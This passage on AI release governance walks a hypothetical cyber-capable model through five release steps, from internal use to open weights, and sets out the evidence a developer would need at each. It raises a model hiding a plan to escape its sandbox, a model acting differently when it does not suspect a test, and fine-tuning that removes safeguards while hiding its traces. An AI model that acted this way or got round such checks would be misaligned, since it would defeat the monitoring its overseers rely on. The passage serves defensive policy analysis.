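The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as Toh and Jain describe them, set thresholds for dangerous abilities and require stronger security and safeguards for a model that crosses one. A company can use tests of behaviour to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework came a little closer to a requirement about reasoning by proposing to monitor a model's written reasoning once the model became good enough at scheming. In 2024 Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched three ways to argue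 that a more dangerous future model was safe. One relied on interpretability, one on monitoring and one on the incentives that training creates, so interpretability was optional.

### One model through five steps

The table illustrates what a developer might ask for at each release step, using a hypothetical model that is better than any open model at finding unknown flaws in widely used software and writing working attacks. The model usually refuses hostile requests, and a separate filter blocks many of those it doesn't refuse. No company or government has adopted these requirements.

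| Step | Can the developer end access? | Who could leak or alter the model? | Evidence needed before the step | What internal evidence could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes, if it knows where every copy is | Staff, intruders, the model's own agents | A sandbox that experts have attacked, and monitors who can stop a run | Signs of concealment that the written reasoning omits |
| Vetted testers | Yes, if testers never hold the files | The above, and anyone who takes over a tester's account | Tests of ability without refusals or filter, and checks on testers and security | Whether the model behaves differently when it does not suspect a test |
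| Hosted access | Yes, within hours | The above, and rivals who distil its answers | Outside attacks on the filter, a tested shutdown, and a comparison with other models | Recognition of hostile requests in disguise |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes, including altered versions | The above, and customers who alter it through the service | Screening of training data and a test of every altered version | Changes from training that ordinary tests miss |
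| Open weights | No | Anyone | Worst-case fine-tuning with a wide safety margin, and proof that defenders are ready | Dormant abilities that later techniques might bring out |

In the first two rows, internal evidence helps because the model may hide something, such as a plan to leave its sandbox. Anthropic has already used such evidence on Claude, so a developer could reasonably require it of itself before giving anyone outside the company access.

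At the hosted step, the developer should also test how long it takes to detect attackers, for example by having its own staff pose as them and counting the hours until somebody notices.

Internal evidence may have its clearest practical use in hosted fine-tuning, where a customer can train the model on data that looks harmless and still remove its safeguards. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning with auditing agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) showed that an AI agent with access to the customer's training data, among other things, could detect harmful training before the altered model went into use. A provider could also compare the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, looking for traces like those Cywiński and colleagues found in their narrowly trained models. An attacker could hide the traces, as those researchers did, so the comparison should supplement the other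 checks. The provider can also keep improving the comparison and delete any altered version it catches later.

For open weights, the worst-case test would probably rule out release quickly. The model is dangerous because it is good at finding flaws, and the developer can't remove that ability without also removing the model's value to defenders. Explaining how the model finds flaws would not make it safer to publish, and signs of dormant abilities could only add to the danger that the tests had already shown.

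The developer would learn more from counting the flaws that remain unrepaired. Suppose vetted defenders use the model to find 1,000 serious flaws and repair half of the remaining ones every three months. After a year, about 60 are left. Publishing the weights at that point would expose far fewer systems than publishing them immediately, although someone could then train the model to find flaws that the defenders had missed.
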